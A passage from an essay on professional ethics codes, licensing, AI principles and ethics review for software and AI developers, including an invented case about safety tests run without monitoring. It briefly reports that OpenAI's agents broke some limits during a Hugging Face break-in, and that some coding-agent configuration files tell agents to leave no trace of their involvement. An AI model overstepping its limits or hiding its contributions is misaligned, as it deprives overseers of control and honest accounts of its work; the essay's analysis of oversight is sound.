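Following rules can also conflict with the public good. In its Code of Ethics, the ACM tells developers to follow laws and company policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them. Developers should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and they must accept responsibility if they do break it. Accepting responsibility is hard for an employee who may lose her job, and the Code can't protect her because only legislation can give legal protection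 to people who report wrongdoing.

Both codes expressly deny being an algorithm that produces answers. The Software Engineering Code suggests considering how a reasonably well-informed public would view a decision and how it would affect the people with least power. The ACM offers a method called CARE:

1. **Consider** who is involved and what the consequences for them may be.
2. **Analyse** their rights, the technical facts and the relevant clauses.
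3. **Review** the possible actions, along with the responsibilities and policies that limit them.
4. **Evaluate** whether the decision is justified and could guide similar cases.

The ACM's booklet applies CARE to a fictional case in which a web host refuses to remove criminal software. A security team considers releasing a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminals' services. Releasing it would normally breach the rules on avoiding harm and on unauthorised access. The ACM concludes that the team may go ahead because other approaches have failed and the services are clearly harmful, but that the team must add precautions to protect the host's innocent customers.

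The answer in this example depends heavily on the facts. If the worm were likely to spread beyond its target, the same clauses could easily support the opposite answer. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, made the Code sound simpler. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes him as saying that the Code answers "a thousand times" whether developers should facilitate things that are bad for society, and that the answer is no. But developers mostly disagree about whether something is bad for society, or whether a rival's version would be worse.

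### What the societies can enforce

A professional society can discipline its members and sometimes people who take part in its activities, but not companies. It has little power over a developer or chief executive who never joins and stays away from its conferences.

Under the ACM's 2022 procedure, a person normally has 180 days to complain about a member. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue the complaint and can decline it if a court or another organisation is already dealing with the matter. If the complaint goes ahead, the ACM tries to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. Penalties for a violation range from a letter of admonishment to bans on publishing or attending conferences, suspension and expulsion. The 2022 procedure gave a member who disagreed the option of a hearing before the ACM's Council, where a sanction needed the votes of three-quarters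 of all Council members, but appeals now go to an ACM committee.

The IEEE accepts complaints from anyone with personal knowledge of a violation. Under its bylaws (IEEE, 2022), two-thirds of a hearing board must find cause for discipline, and two-thirds of the directors present must then uphold the finding. The board can censure, suspend or expel a member, or withdraw a senior grade. The AAAI can also suspend or expel members, while the Software Engineering Code has no complaints procedure of its own.

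Losing membership in a professional society does a software engineer fairly little harm. She loses access to its journals and committees, and perhaps a title, but may keep her job. A doctor who loses her licence, by contrast, can't legally treat patients anywhere that licence applied. A publishing ban could hurt an academic researcher more, but independent foundations run several of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, and many frontier developers don't need to publish.

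Outsiders can't easily tell how often the societies punish unsafe work. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* records dozens of meetings about complaints in the year to June 2024, but doesn't separate out harassment cases, which the ACM committee also handles. One public IEEE case, a five-year suspension announced in IEEE Spectrum (2023), involved the clause on harassment. Professional societies normally keep cases confidential, although Communications of the ACM describes a draft policy for disclosing more about violations than is usual.

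According to the same report from Wolf, only four of the committee's 21 members came from industry, as far as Wolf knew, and it spent $5,000 exploring the Code's role in AI ethics. A volunteer committee on that budget could hardly investigate a training run at OpenAI, even if the company let it in.

A society can also help members who get into trouble for following its code. The IEEE may publish a statement supporting an engineer whose livelihood is at risk, or file a court brief on the ethical principle involved. It filed such a brief in 1975 for three engineers whom the Bay Area Rapid Transit system had dismissed after they warned about its automatic train controls. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public. The engineers settled out of court, so the court did not rule on that argument.

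### Licences and oaths

Licensing would make these duties enforceable. The computer scientist David Parnas long argued that people who write software that lives depend on should meet legally enforced standards, as other engineers do. A licence could guarantee some minimum competence and make it easier for a developer to refuse a dangerous task, since any licensed replacement would have the same duty to refuse.

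The National Society of Professional Engineers represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its code says that an engineer whose superiors overrule her when lives or property are in danger "shall notify" her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The ACM code says only that whistleblowing may be necessary.

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM opposed the idea the following year, calling it premature and doubting that it would make software more reliable. The organisation that sets American engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013 but dropped it after 2019, when only 81 people had taken it. Most software jobs didn't require the licence, so few people had a reason to get one. This is evidence that a voluntary licence attracts little interest, but it doesn't show what a compulsory one would do.

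Licensing developers would be harder in frontier AI. Examiners would have to decide what a competent developer knows in a field where important methods may be only a year old. Regulators would have to decide who needs a licence, since a model's behaviour depends on researchers, data workers, evaluators and product managers. Strict entry rules might keep out capable people and would probably benefit companies that already employ licence holders.

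A narrower licence seems more promising. A law could require a licensed evaluator to sign the main safety assessment before a company releases a frontier model, much as a licensed engineer signs the plans for a bridge. Executives would still decide whether to release the model, but they would need the signature of someone who could lose her licence as well as her job. This would help only if the evaluator had full access to the evidence and the company couldn't replace her when she declined to sign.

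An oath would be easier to introduce. In 2018 Microsoft's Brad Smith and Harry Shum raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for programmers in *The Future Computed*, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni soon drafted one for AI practitioners. Supporters hope that a public promise will make people take their duties more seriously and give colleagues something to cite when they object.

The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to attribute doctors' good conduct to the oath itself. Doctors also have long training, licensing boards and direct contact with patients, while a developer may never meet the people her model affects. An oath to avoid harm would leave her with the same questions as the codes do, and even less text to help answer them.

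### Lists of AI principles

Besides the societies' codes, companies, governments and campaign groups have published many lists of principles for AI. The Asilomar principles, among the best known, came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in California in January 2017. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was among those who endorsed the list.

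The Asilomar principles anticipated the concerns of frontier developers better than the professional codes did. One calls on development teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another calls for strict safety and control measures for AI that improves itself, a prospect that worried many employees nine years later. But the principles include no complaints procedure and no guidance for individuals when development goes wrong, such as an engineer whose manager ignores a warning.

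Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Academic databases don't include most guidelines, so the team searched the web, checked existing collections and followed references from one document to another. They coded the ethical terms in each document and grouped the terms under 11 principles.

| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
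|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines" (2019) reviewed 84 documents and found no principle common to all of them. It found agreement emerging around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed widely in what they meant by these principles and how they proposed to apply them. Transparency, for instance, could mean explaining a model's decisions or telling people that a company uses their data. The review covered only the few languages its team could read, and most of the documents came from rich countries, so the findings reflect what institutions in those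 countries published before 2020 rather than worldwide agreement.

Professional codes use many of the same vague words as lists of principles, but they assign duties to individual people. When a list of principles includes "transparency", it may be unclear whether a company, a regulator or anyone at all is responsible for it. Clause 1.3 of the ACM Code requires a developer who knows about a problem to personally tell the appropriate people.

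### The codes applied to the invented case

The engineer in the invented case has a week until the launch, and her manager doesn't want to delay it to add the missing monitoring.

Clause 1.2 of the ACM Code requires her to report the gap, and telling her manager was a reasonable start. She should also use the records she is allowed to see to establish what she can, such as which tests lacked monitoring and for how long. Clauses 2.06 and 2.07 of the Software Engineering Code support this by directing engineers to document problems, collect evidence and report to their employer. Neither code gives her a reason to copy secret files she has no permission to access.

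She should then go above her manager. Clause 2.5 of the ACM Code requires developers to report anything that might create a major risk, and the obvious people to tell are those deciding on the release. Clause 1.04 of the Software Engineering Code covers potential danger as long as her belief is reasonable, so she doesn't need proof that the model has done anything harmful. Her report should be accurate and state that the monitoring was off and that she doesn't know what the model did in the meantime.

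She should refuse if her manager asks her to sign a summary that implies the tests had full monitoring. Signing would breach clause 1.3 of the ACM Code and clause 1.06 of the Software Engineering Code, which both forbid deception. If her job includes approving the test results, clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code allows her to do so only if she has a well-founded belief that the software is safe. Clause 3.10, which requires adequate testing, gives her another reason to ask for the tests to be repeated.

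Her manager has probably fallen short of the codes as well. The public good should be the central concern under clause 3.1 of the ACM Code, but the manager mentioned only the schedule. Wanting to avoid a delay isn't unethical in itself, though, and the manager may know about other safeguards that make the missing monitoring less serious. Punishing her for persisting would breach clause 5.12 of the Software Engineering Code.

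Going outside the company is much harder to judge. If the gap broke the law or the company's own safety framework, the ACM's exception to confidentiality would let her disclose it, but only to an appropriate authority. If the framework didn't require monitoring for these tests, she would have to argue that the gap breached the ACM Code itself, perhaps because nobody had analysed the risks properly. The Software Engineering Code gives her more freedom to disclose, but under clause 6.12 she should still raise the matter with the people involved unless that is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. She has spoken to only one manager and has a week left, so both codes favour trying the company's other channels first.

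A complaint to the ACM wouldn't help in time. Even if her manager were a member, the preliminary inquiry alone could take six months, and the ACM has no power to postpone a launch. It also expects complainants to keep the proceedings confidential, except with lawyers and close family, so she would have to be careful about what she said publicly afterwards.

The codes leave the hardest decisions to her. If senior executives hear her concerns and decide to release the model anyway, neither code specifies whether that is a failure to act or a judgement she should respect. The executives may know of other tests that make up for the gap. The codes also don't specify how likely or severe a harm must be to outweigh her promise of secrecy, or whether she should resign if she can neither fix the problem nor disclose it.

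## Whether codes change decisions, and how teams put principles into practice

A professional code can help the engineer in the invented case only if reading it changes what she does. The best-known experiment found no sign that reading a code changes decisions, but it tested brief exposure, not years of working under a code. Research on companies suggests that enforcement and culture matter more than the text. Several methods therefore try to build ethical principles into daily work.

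### The experiment on the ACM Code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven awkward situations at work. Seven came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, on subjects such as collecting users' data, and four came from an earlier study of business students. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided a small pilot group, because a code can't change many answers to an easy question.

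Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. In every scenario, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

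The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly in any scenario, among students or professionals. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, at least for the students. The researchers tracked whether students opened the full Code and how long they spent on the background page, and excluding the two who had barely looked didn't change the results. One scenario resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's cars contained software that cut emissions only during official inspections. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code, 21 were willing to write software to evade tests, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

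The study is good evidence that showing developers a code shortly before a decision won't change their choices much, but it can't rule out smaller effects. In the scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of professionals with the Code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of those without it. The study was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of about 50 people would reliably detect only differences of more than 25 percentage points.

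The control group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the Code with a general reminder about ethics. Neither group had training, colleagues who used the Code or a manager who enforced it. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and refusing an order is much easier in a questionnaire than at work.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, nevertheless concludes from the study that codes have almost no effect and don't change tech professionals' behaviour. That goes too far, since the experiment didn't measure behaviour. Murphy-Hill was more cautious, saying that the researchers were "unable to find any effect", as quoted by their university, NC State (2018).

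A side result may be more useful to teachers. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while some of the others would. The researchers suggest developers may make better decisions when they can connect a choice with a well-known disaster. But they didn't randomly assign students to know the story, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

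Experiments of this kind remain rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found only two that used controlled experiments. Most researchers interviewed or surveyed practitioners, so much of the evidence about what works is self-reported.

### Codes inside companies

Outside computing, the evidence is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect.

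The best synthesis is probably a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, which statistically combined many studies of unethical decisions at work. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) summarises its finding that having a code makes no discernible difference by itself, and that codes reduce unethical behaviour only where organisations build them into their culture and actively enforce them. Companies that enforce their codes may also hire and manage more carefully, so enforcement may not explain the whole reduction. Still, the finding fits the ACM experiment well, because that experiment tested a code without enforcement.

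### Why agreement on principles settles so little

Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine to explain why shared principles may be less effective in AI than they have been in health care. Developers have no common goal and no licence to lose. They also have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests a doctor has a recognised duty to put first. Mittelstadt argues that a company's employees owe this kind of duty mainly to shareholders. The professional codes contradict this, but no employer has to follow them.

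Medicine has also had centuries to learn from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and American research rules of the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and professional boards then applied general duties to particular cases and revised those duties. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different traditions and work in large teams, where it is hard to trace a problem to one person's decision.

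The most important part of Mittelstadt's argument is that agreement on a principle doesn't justify any particular requirement derived from it, so each step towards practice needs its own justification. People with different political and philosophical beliefs can reasonably mean different things by "fairness". Two engineers can both endorse fairness and still build different hiring software if one wants it to select men and women at the same rate and the other wants it to give equally qualified people the same chance.

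This comparison may make medicine look too good, since its principles didn't prevent the abuses that led to its modern rules, as Mittelstadt acknowledges. Principles can still be useful, but the comparison shows that they need institutions behind them. Some of those institutions now exist, because California and the European Union have imposed safety duties on frontier AI companies after Mittelstadt wrote. These laws apply to companies, which fits Mittelstadt's call to shift attention from unethical individuals to unethical organisations.

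Hagendorff compared 21 major sets of AI guidelines and attributed their weakness to incentives. Companies build AI to make money and often treat speed as essential, so the easiest course is to skip ethical questions. Engineers usually have little ethical training and no organisational power to object, and only two of the documents discussed protection for whistleblowers. Nothing happens to people who ignore the guidelines. Hagendorff quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Companies can also benefit from publishing guidelines, because doing so lets them tell legislators that the industry already governs itself.

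Incentives don't always favour haste or dishonesty. By 2017 the emissions scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion, probably far more than honest engineering would have cost. But the managers who gain from a quick launch may have left before the company has to pay, so Hagendorff's explanation is still largely convincing.

His main remedy is less so. He wants ethics to build developers' character, including the courage to refuse wrong actions, and not just give them rules. But braver developers would still have the same employers and deadlines. His other proposals, such as new laws, independent audits and bodies that hear complaints, would change the incentives.

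### What a code can do at other times

Defenders of codes can reply that a code may have most of its effect before or after a decision. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) is critical of codes but cites the philosopher Michael Davis, who thought codes also give people a standard for judging engineers and help define the profession. McNamara's team mentions that a code can help a company train its staff and give an employee a reason to decline an unethical task. A one-sitting experiment can't detect any of these effects.

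The evidence is strongest for codes' role in educating practitioners. In several interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said they had realised the importance of responsible AI when their companies introduced policies on it. Europeans often credited the EU's data protection law, and Australians credited their government's AI principles. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people notice written rules, particularly when a government or employer backs them.

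A code could also help someone who objects. At Volkswagen, engineers complained to management but didn't go to the authorities. The engineer in the invented case can show her manager the clause on reporting risks. He then has to disagree with a professional society as well as with her, which may make her objection harder to dismiss.

Courts and employers might use codes to decide what a competent professional should have done. The IEEE asked for something similar in the Bay Area Rapid Transit case but never got a ruling. Mittelstadt notes that the law has historically not treated software engineering as a profession with its own standard of care, so the argument for using codes this way is weaker for developers than for doctors. An employer can solve part of the problem by writing a code into its contracts and enforcing it.

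### What practitioners find difficult

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 AI practitioners and legal specialists from 20 countries to rate obstacles that the team had found in earlier research. Lack of ethical knowledge came first, with 81.8% agreeing that it was a challenge, followed by the absence of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). People easily agree with items on a prepared list, so the order is probably more informative than the percentages.

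Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners lacked knowledge in more than 120 of their 161 studies. In one, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them and defended the model with the ones they picked. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting data on people's sex, which often fails because other data, such as job history, can reveal it. Since about 2023, practitioners have become more aware of ethical problems and more likely to use tools to address them, but they still lack the necessary skills.

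Even people who know what to do can't always do it. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that companies' AI ethics staff have limited authority to make decisions and rely on informal relationships with product teams. They can win changes by appealing to legal compliance or product quality, but these arguments don't cover many other ethical concerns. In the 25 interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), ethics workers described mostly positive reactions to their goals but considerable friction when they tried to achieve them.

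Overly general guidance makes this worse. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier research showing that ethical frameworks often fail to tell people what to do. Corrêa and colleagues describe interviews at three Finnish health-care start-ups, where developers accepted transparency as a goal but didn't formally pursue it. One interviewee said the team's responsibility was to keep the project on schedule.

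### Methods for turning principles into work

Teams have several ways to make principles specific enough to use.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Team deliberation | A feature that the team is about to build, and the values it affects | A design choice with reasons |
| Checklist | A standard set of questions about a project | Answers, and tasks for whatever is unresolved |
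| Ethical user story | The need or worry of a person the system affects | A short requirement that says who needs what, and why |
| Datasheet or model card | Facts about how a team made a dataset or model, how well it works and where it fails | A document for other developers and users |
| IEEE 7000 | A plan for a system, and the values of the people it affects | Ranked values, and requirements that engineers can trace back to them |

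Gogoll and colleagues recommend team deliberation because codes list values without ranking them. Privacy and transparency, for example, often conflict. Professional athletes may have to accept location tracking as part of drug testing, but users of a navigation app would rightly object to the same tracking. Developers can use a code that contains both values to justify almost any compromise, so they may pick the value that suits the product they have already built.

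The method has three steps. The team first identifies the values at stake. It then examines them by asking whether it would want everyone to act this way in similar cases, whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and what attitudes the product encourages. Finally, it looks for a solution that engineers can build. A robot that cares for elderly people may need a camera to detect a fall, but it could blur the images or avoid storing them.

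Gogoll's team didn't test whether deliberation leads to better products. A development team under pressure could also use the discussion to find respectable reasons for what it already wanted to do. The method also leaves it to management, politicians and society to decide whether to build the robot at all. That is a serious limitation at a frontier AI company, where developers' deepest doubts are often about whether to build a more capable model.

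Checklists need less time and skill. According to Deng and colleagues, earlier studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in daily work, but by 2024 researchers had found data scientists and product managers adapting the questions to their own tools. Adapting the questions can make a checklist more relevant, but it can also let a team replace an awkward question with an easy one. People can also tick every box without thinking, especially if nobody reads their answers.

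Ethical user stories adapt a format that software teams already use for ordinary requirements. A team building recruitment software might write, "As a job applicant, I want to know that software rejected me, so that I can ask a person to look again." Ideally, such a story comes from a real applicant. But Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly involve users indirectly and only after deciding on the main features. Developers may then write what they imagine applicants want, and they can easily forget people who never use the product but suffer from its effects.

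In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document to accompany each dataset. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a datasheet covers the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A model card is a similar document for a trained model, covering its intended uses, performance and possible harms.

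Such documents quickly go out of date when a team keeps changing its model, and it is often unclear who should maintain them. They may also reveal a problem without stopping anyone from using the data. *TEDI* (2025) used 143 questions to assess the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine different types of data, such as text and images. It concluded that many datasets commonly used in research don't meet minimum ethical standards.

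The most elaborate of these methods is IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021. A team describes how people will use a system and whom it may affect, finds out what those people value, and ranks the values. It then turns them into requirements and checks the design against them. The standard prescribes a process but leaves the choice of values to the team, so a company can follow every step and still give safety too little weight. Mittelstadt criticizes value-based design methods more broadly, arguing that teams can use them to bring values into the process but struggle to show how far the finished product reflects those values. IEEE 7000 is also poorly suited to frontier models because their abilities are hard to specify in advance.

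### From a principle to a test

Suppose that the engineer's company wants to prevent another gap in monitoring. It could start from the ACM Code's duty to disclose a system's limitations and proceed as follows:

1. The team names a specific failure: executives approve a model without learning that some of its safety tests ran unmonitored.
2. It writes a rule: no test result may enter the release report unless a monitoring record covers the whole test.
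3. It writes software that compares the times of each test with the monitoring records and rejects any result with a gap.
4. It checks the software by submitting a result with a ten-minute gap, which the software must reject.

The requirement is now testable, but it covers much less than the principle. A complete record doesn't show that the monitor would have detected a forbidden action, so the team should also plant one and check that the monitor raises an alarm. Neither test shows the executives whether the model is safe enough to release. Somebody also has to compare the requirement with the original principle from time to time, or the company may meet the requirement but forget its purpose.

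### Ethical rules for coding agents

Developers now also write rules for coding agents, which write, test and change software. They put these rules in configuration files, which may describe a whole project, give instructions for one kind of task, or contain settings that block certain actions.

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, October 2026) covers 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Two language models compared each section of each file with Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and the researchers counted a file if either model found a relevant statement. They checked the method against their own reading of 1,055 files, and estimated that about 85% of the files it flagged were relevant and that it caught about 89% of all relevant files. They then analysed 702 samples by hand.

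The models found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects.

| Principle | Share of files | Most common type of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes and their consequences |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other sensitive data from leaking |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid causing damage while working |
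| Fairness | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people challenge the agent's decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave people as the authors of their work |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid burdening the project's community |

The headline figure probably overstates how much developers think about ethics. The study counted any instruction that matched a principle, whatever the motive. A programmer who forbids an agent to publish passwords, for example, may only want to avoid trouble. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. The sample also excludes private company code, including that of frontier AI companies.

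None of the 93 fairness files the researchers read closely mentioned bias or discrimination. Overall, 57% of the samples named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20% named the software's users or society. Mittelstadt worried that principles were too vague to guide anyone. Developers have made them precise in these files, but mainly where they protect the people building the software.

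When agents write much of the code, developers make fewer small decisions, and more of their responsibility lies in giving instructions and approving results. Of 95 accountability files, 57 required approval before the agent acted, and only 15 called for a person to review its output. Developers can easily start approving changes out of habit, particularly since earlier research found that users of coding assistants often write less secure code but believe it is more secure. An engineer who approves dozens of changes a day may take the blame for an error she had little chance of noticing.

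The study didn't test whether agents obey these instructions. OpenAI's agents broke some limits during the Hugging Face break-in but kept to another, so a written rule doesn't guarantee compliance. A technical block is more dependable for narrow rules. For example, a developer can deny an agent access to the file that holds the passwords, or have a program scan every change for them. Yet settings, automatic scripts and connections to other tools made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content. The true share may be higher, because the method could miss rules that developers wrote only in code.

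Agents make it easier to study whether ethical instructions change decisions. McNamara's team had to ask 168 people what they would do, whereas a company can give an agent the same task a thousand times, with and without an ethical instruction, and record what it does. Gao and colleagues call for such tests on realistic software projects.

Even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would act dishonestly if they required it to. Of the fifteen files in the sample that dealt with crediting AI for its contributions, six included instructions to leave no trace of the agent's involvement.

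## Ethics review of research and products

A team using checklists and user stories judges its own work, whereas in an ethics review people outside the team judge it, ideally while the team can still change its plans. Universities, conferences and companies have set up such reviews, and China requires them by law. Where results are public, reviewers have changed a fair number of projects but stopped very few. Their influence depends mainly on when they see the work and whether the team needs something from them.

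### Universities: review before the grant money

American universities have long had institutional review boards, committees that protect the people who take part in studies. Federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the research. A project that trains a model on existing data may therefore get no ethical review at all, whatever people might later do with the model. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill that gap, and Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works. An application for a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) triggers the review:

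1. The applicants write about a page on the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain which design decisions will reduce those risks.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics from different fields comment on each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then discusses the most worrying proposals together.
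4. The panel clears a proposal or asks the applicants to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute decides whether to release the money.

The panel began requiring design decisions after early applicants named a risk and then only argued that it was unlikely. One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project and to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

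The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. The second figure is very uncertain because so few people answered, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The interviews are more informative because researchers had to name what had changed. Four of the sixteen interviewees could name a concrete change, and one of them had rethought the guiding research question to put privacy first. Another interviewee had already collected the data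 that worried the panel, so it was too late to change anything. One researcher who had exchanged several rounds of comments said the last round felt a bit like "busy work", because the panel's questions were never going to alter the design.

The panel sometimes accepted weak commitments. One team planned to measure stress at work with sensors, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. The researchers responded mainly by discussing how they would protect their own data, and didn't address what might happen once someone sold the technology. The panel approved the project after they promised to explain its privacy features in every paper. Those explanations may help other researchers, but employers can ignore them.

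By November 2024, the ESR panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While working through the examples in the ESR's template, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. Their request led the ESR to develop a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

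The rules for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still require applicants to submit an ESR statement, and the institute considers the panel's recommendation when it chooses whom to fund. Each grant is worth at most $75,000, and the panel has influence over academics who need that money but not over companies that pay for their own research.

### Conferences: review when the paper is finished

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The conference chairs, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), reported that thirteen papers also received an ethics review, and that the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. Some authors had to discuss the risks more clearly, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

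The impact statements were less successful. Authors tended to describe their work's effects optimistically, and *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) suggests that they may have been thinking about how reviewers would react. That would be sensible, since describing a serious danger gives a competitor who reviews the paper a reason to reject it. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics.

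NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021, and Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report the results unusually frankly in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The organisers had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper. They accepted eight papers on condition that their authors address ethical concerns, which all of them did, and rejected one because its authors couldn't have fixed the problems in time. In a separate track for datasets, another paper was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

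Chance played a large part in which papers got an ethics review. To test consistency, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, when two people reviewed a paper, both found no ethical issue in about a third of cases and they disagreed in another quarter. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

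More specific questions might help reviewers identify ethical problems. In 2021, NAACL, a conference on language technology, gave its technical reviewers a list of ethics questions, and the reviewers sent 8% of main-track papers to its ethics committee. The questions may not fully explain that rate, because research on language may raise more ethical problems than other AI research.

The current ethics review at NeurIPS is deliberately gentle. According to NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers read up to five papers each, mainly ones flagged by the programme committee, and suggest ways to reduce harm. Only the committee can accept or reject papers, and it rejects them on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

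Timing limits what any conference can do. By the time reviewers read a paper, the authors have collected the data and trained the model, and have often put the paper online. A rejection may deprive a student of a publication she badly needs, but it doesn't undo the work. Frontier AI companies can also choose not to submit their most important research to conferences.

### Google: principles, reviewers and executives

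Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The document listed seven aims and ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. A central team first assessed sensitive projects and consulted senior experts. A council of executives decided the hardest cases.

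These reviewers sometimes blocked sales, which is better evidence of real review than completed forms. By the end of 2018 Google had carried out more than 100 reviews and decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition for the time being. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had also turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat existing racial and gender biases.

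Executives could also overrule or redirect the reviewers. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended against the imminent release of Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, and that their director had removed the recommendation from their assessment. The director, Jen Gennai, replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether to proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. Google launched Bard as an experiment. Even if Gennai was right about the procedure, executives who read only the final version wouldn't have learned that two reviewers had opposed the release.

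#### The external council

On 26 March 2019, Google also announced a council of eight outside advisers, who were to meet four times that year. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the head of a drone company. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

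People who wanted James removed argued that a council on fairness shouldn't include someone who opposed equal rights for some of the people AI might harm. Others thought a council without conservatives would represent only part of the public. A fair selection process might have made either choice easier to defend, but Google picked the members itself. The council would have had little leverage over Google anyway, because it had no power to block a product and Google could abolish it, as it did within nine days.

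#### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known conflict over review at Google concerned research. Timnit Gebru, who had earlier proposed datasheets for datasets, co-led the company's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she, several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models. It warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from text on the web, and people's tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding.

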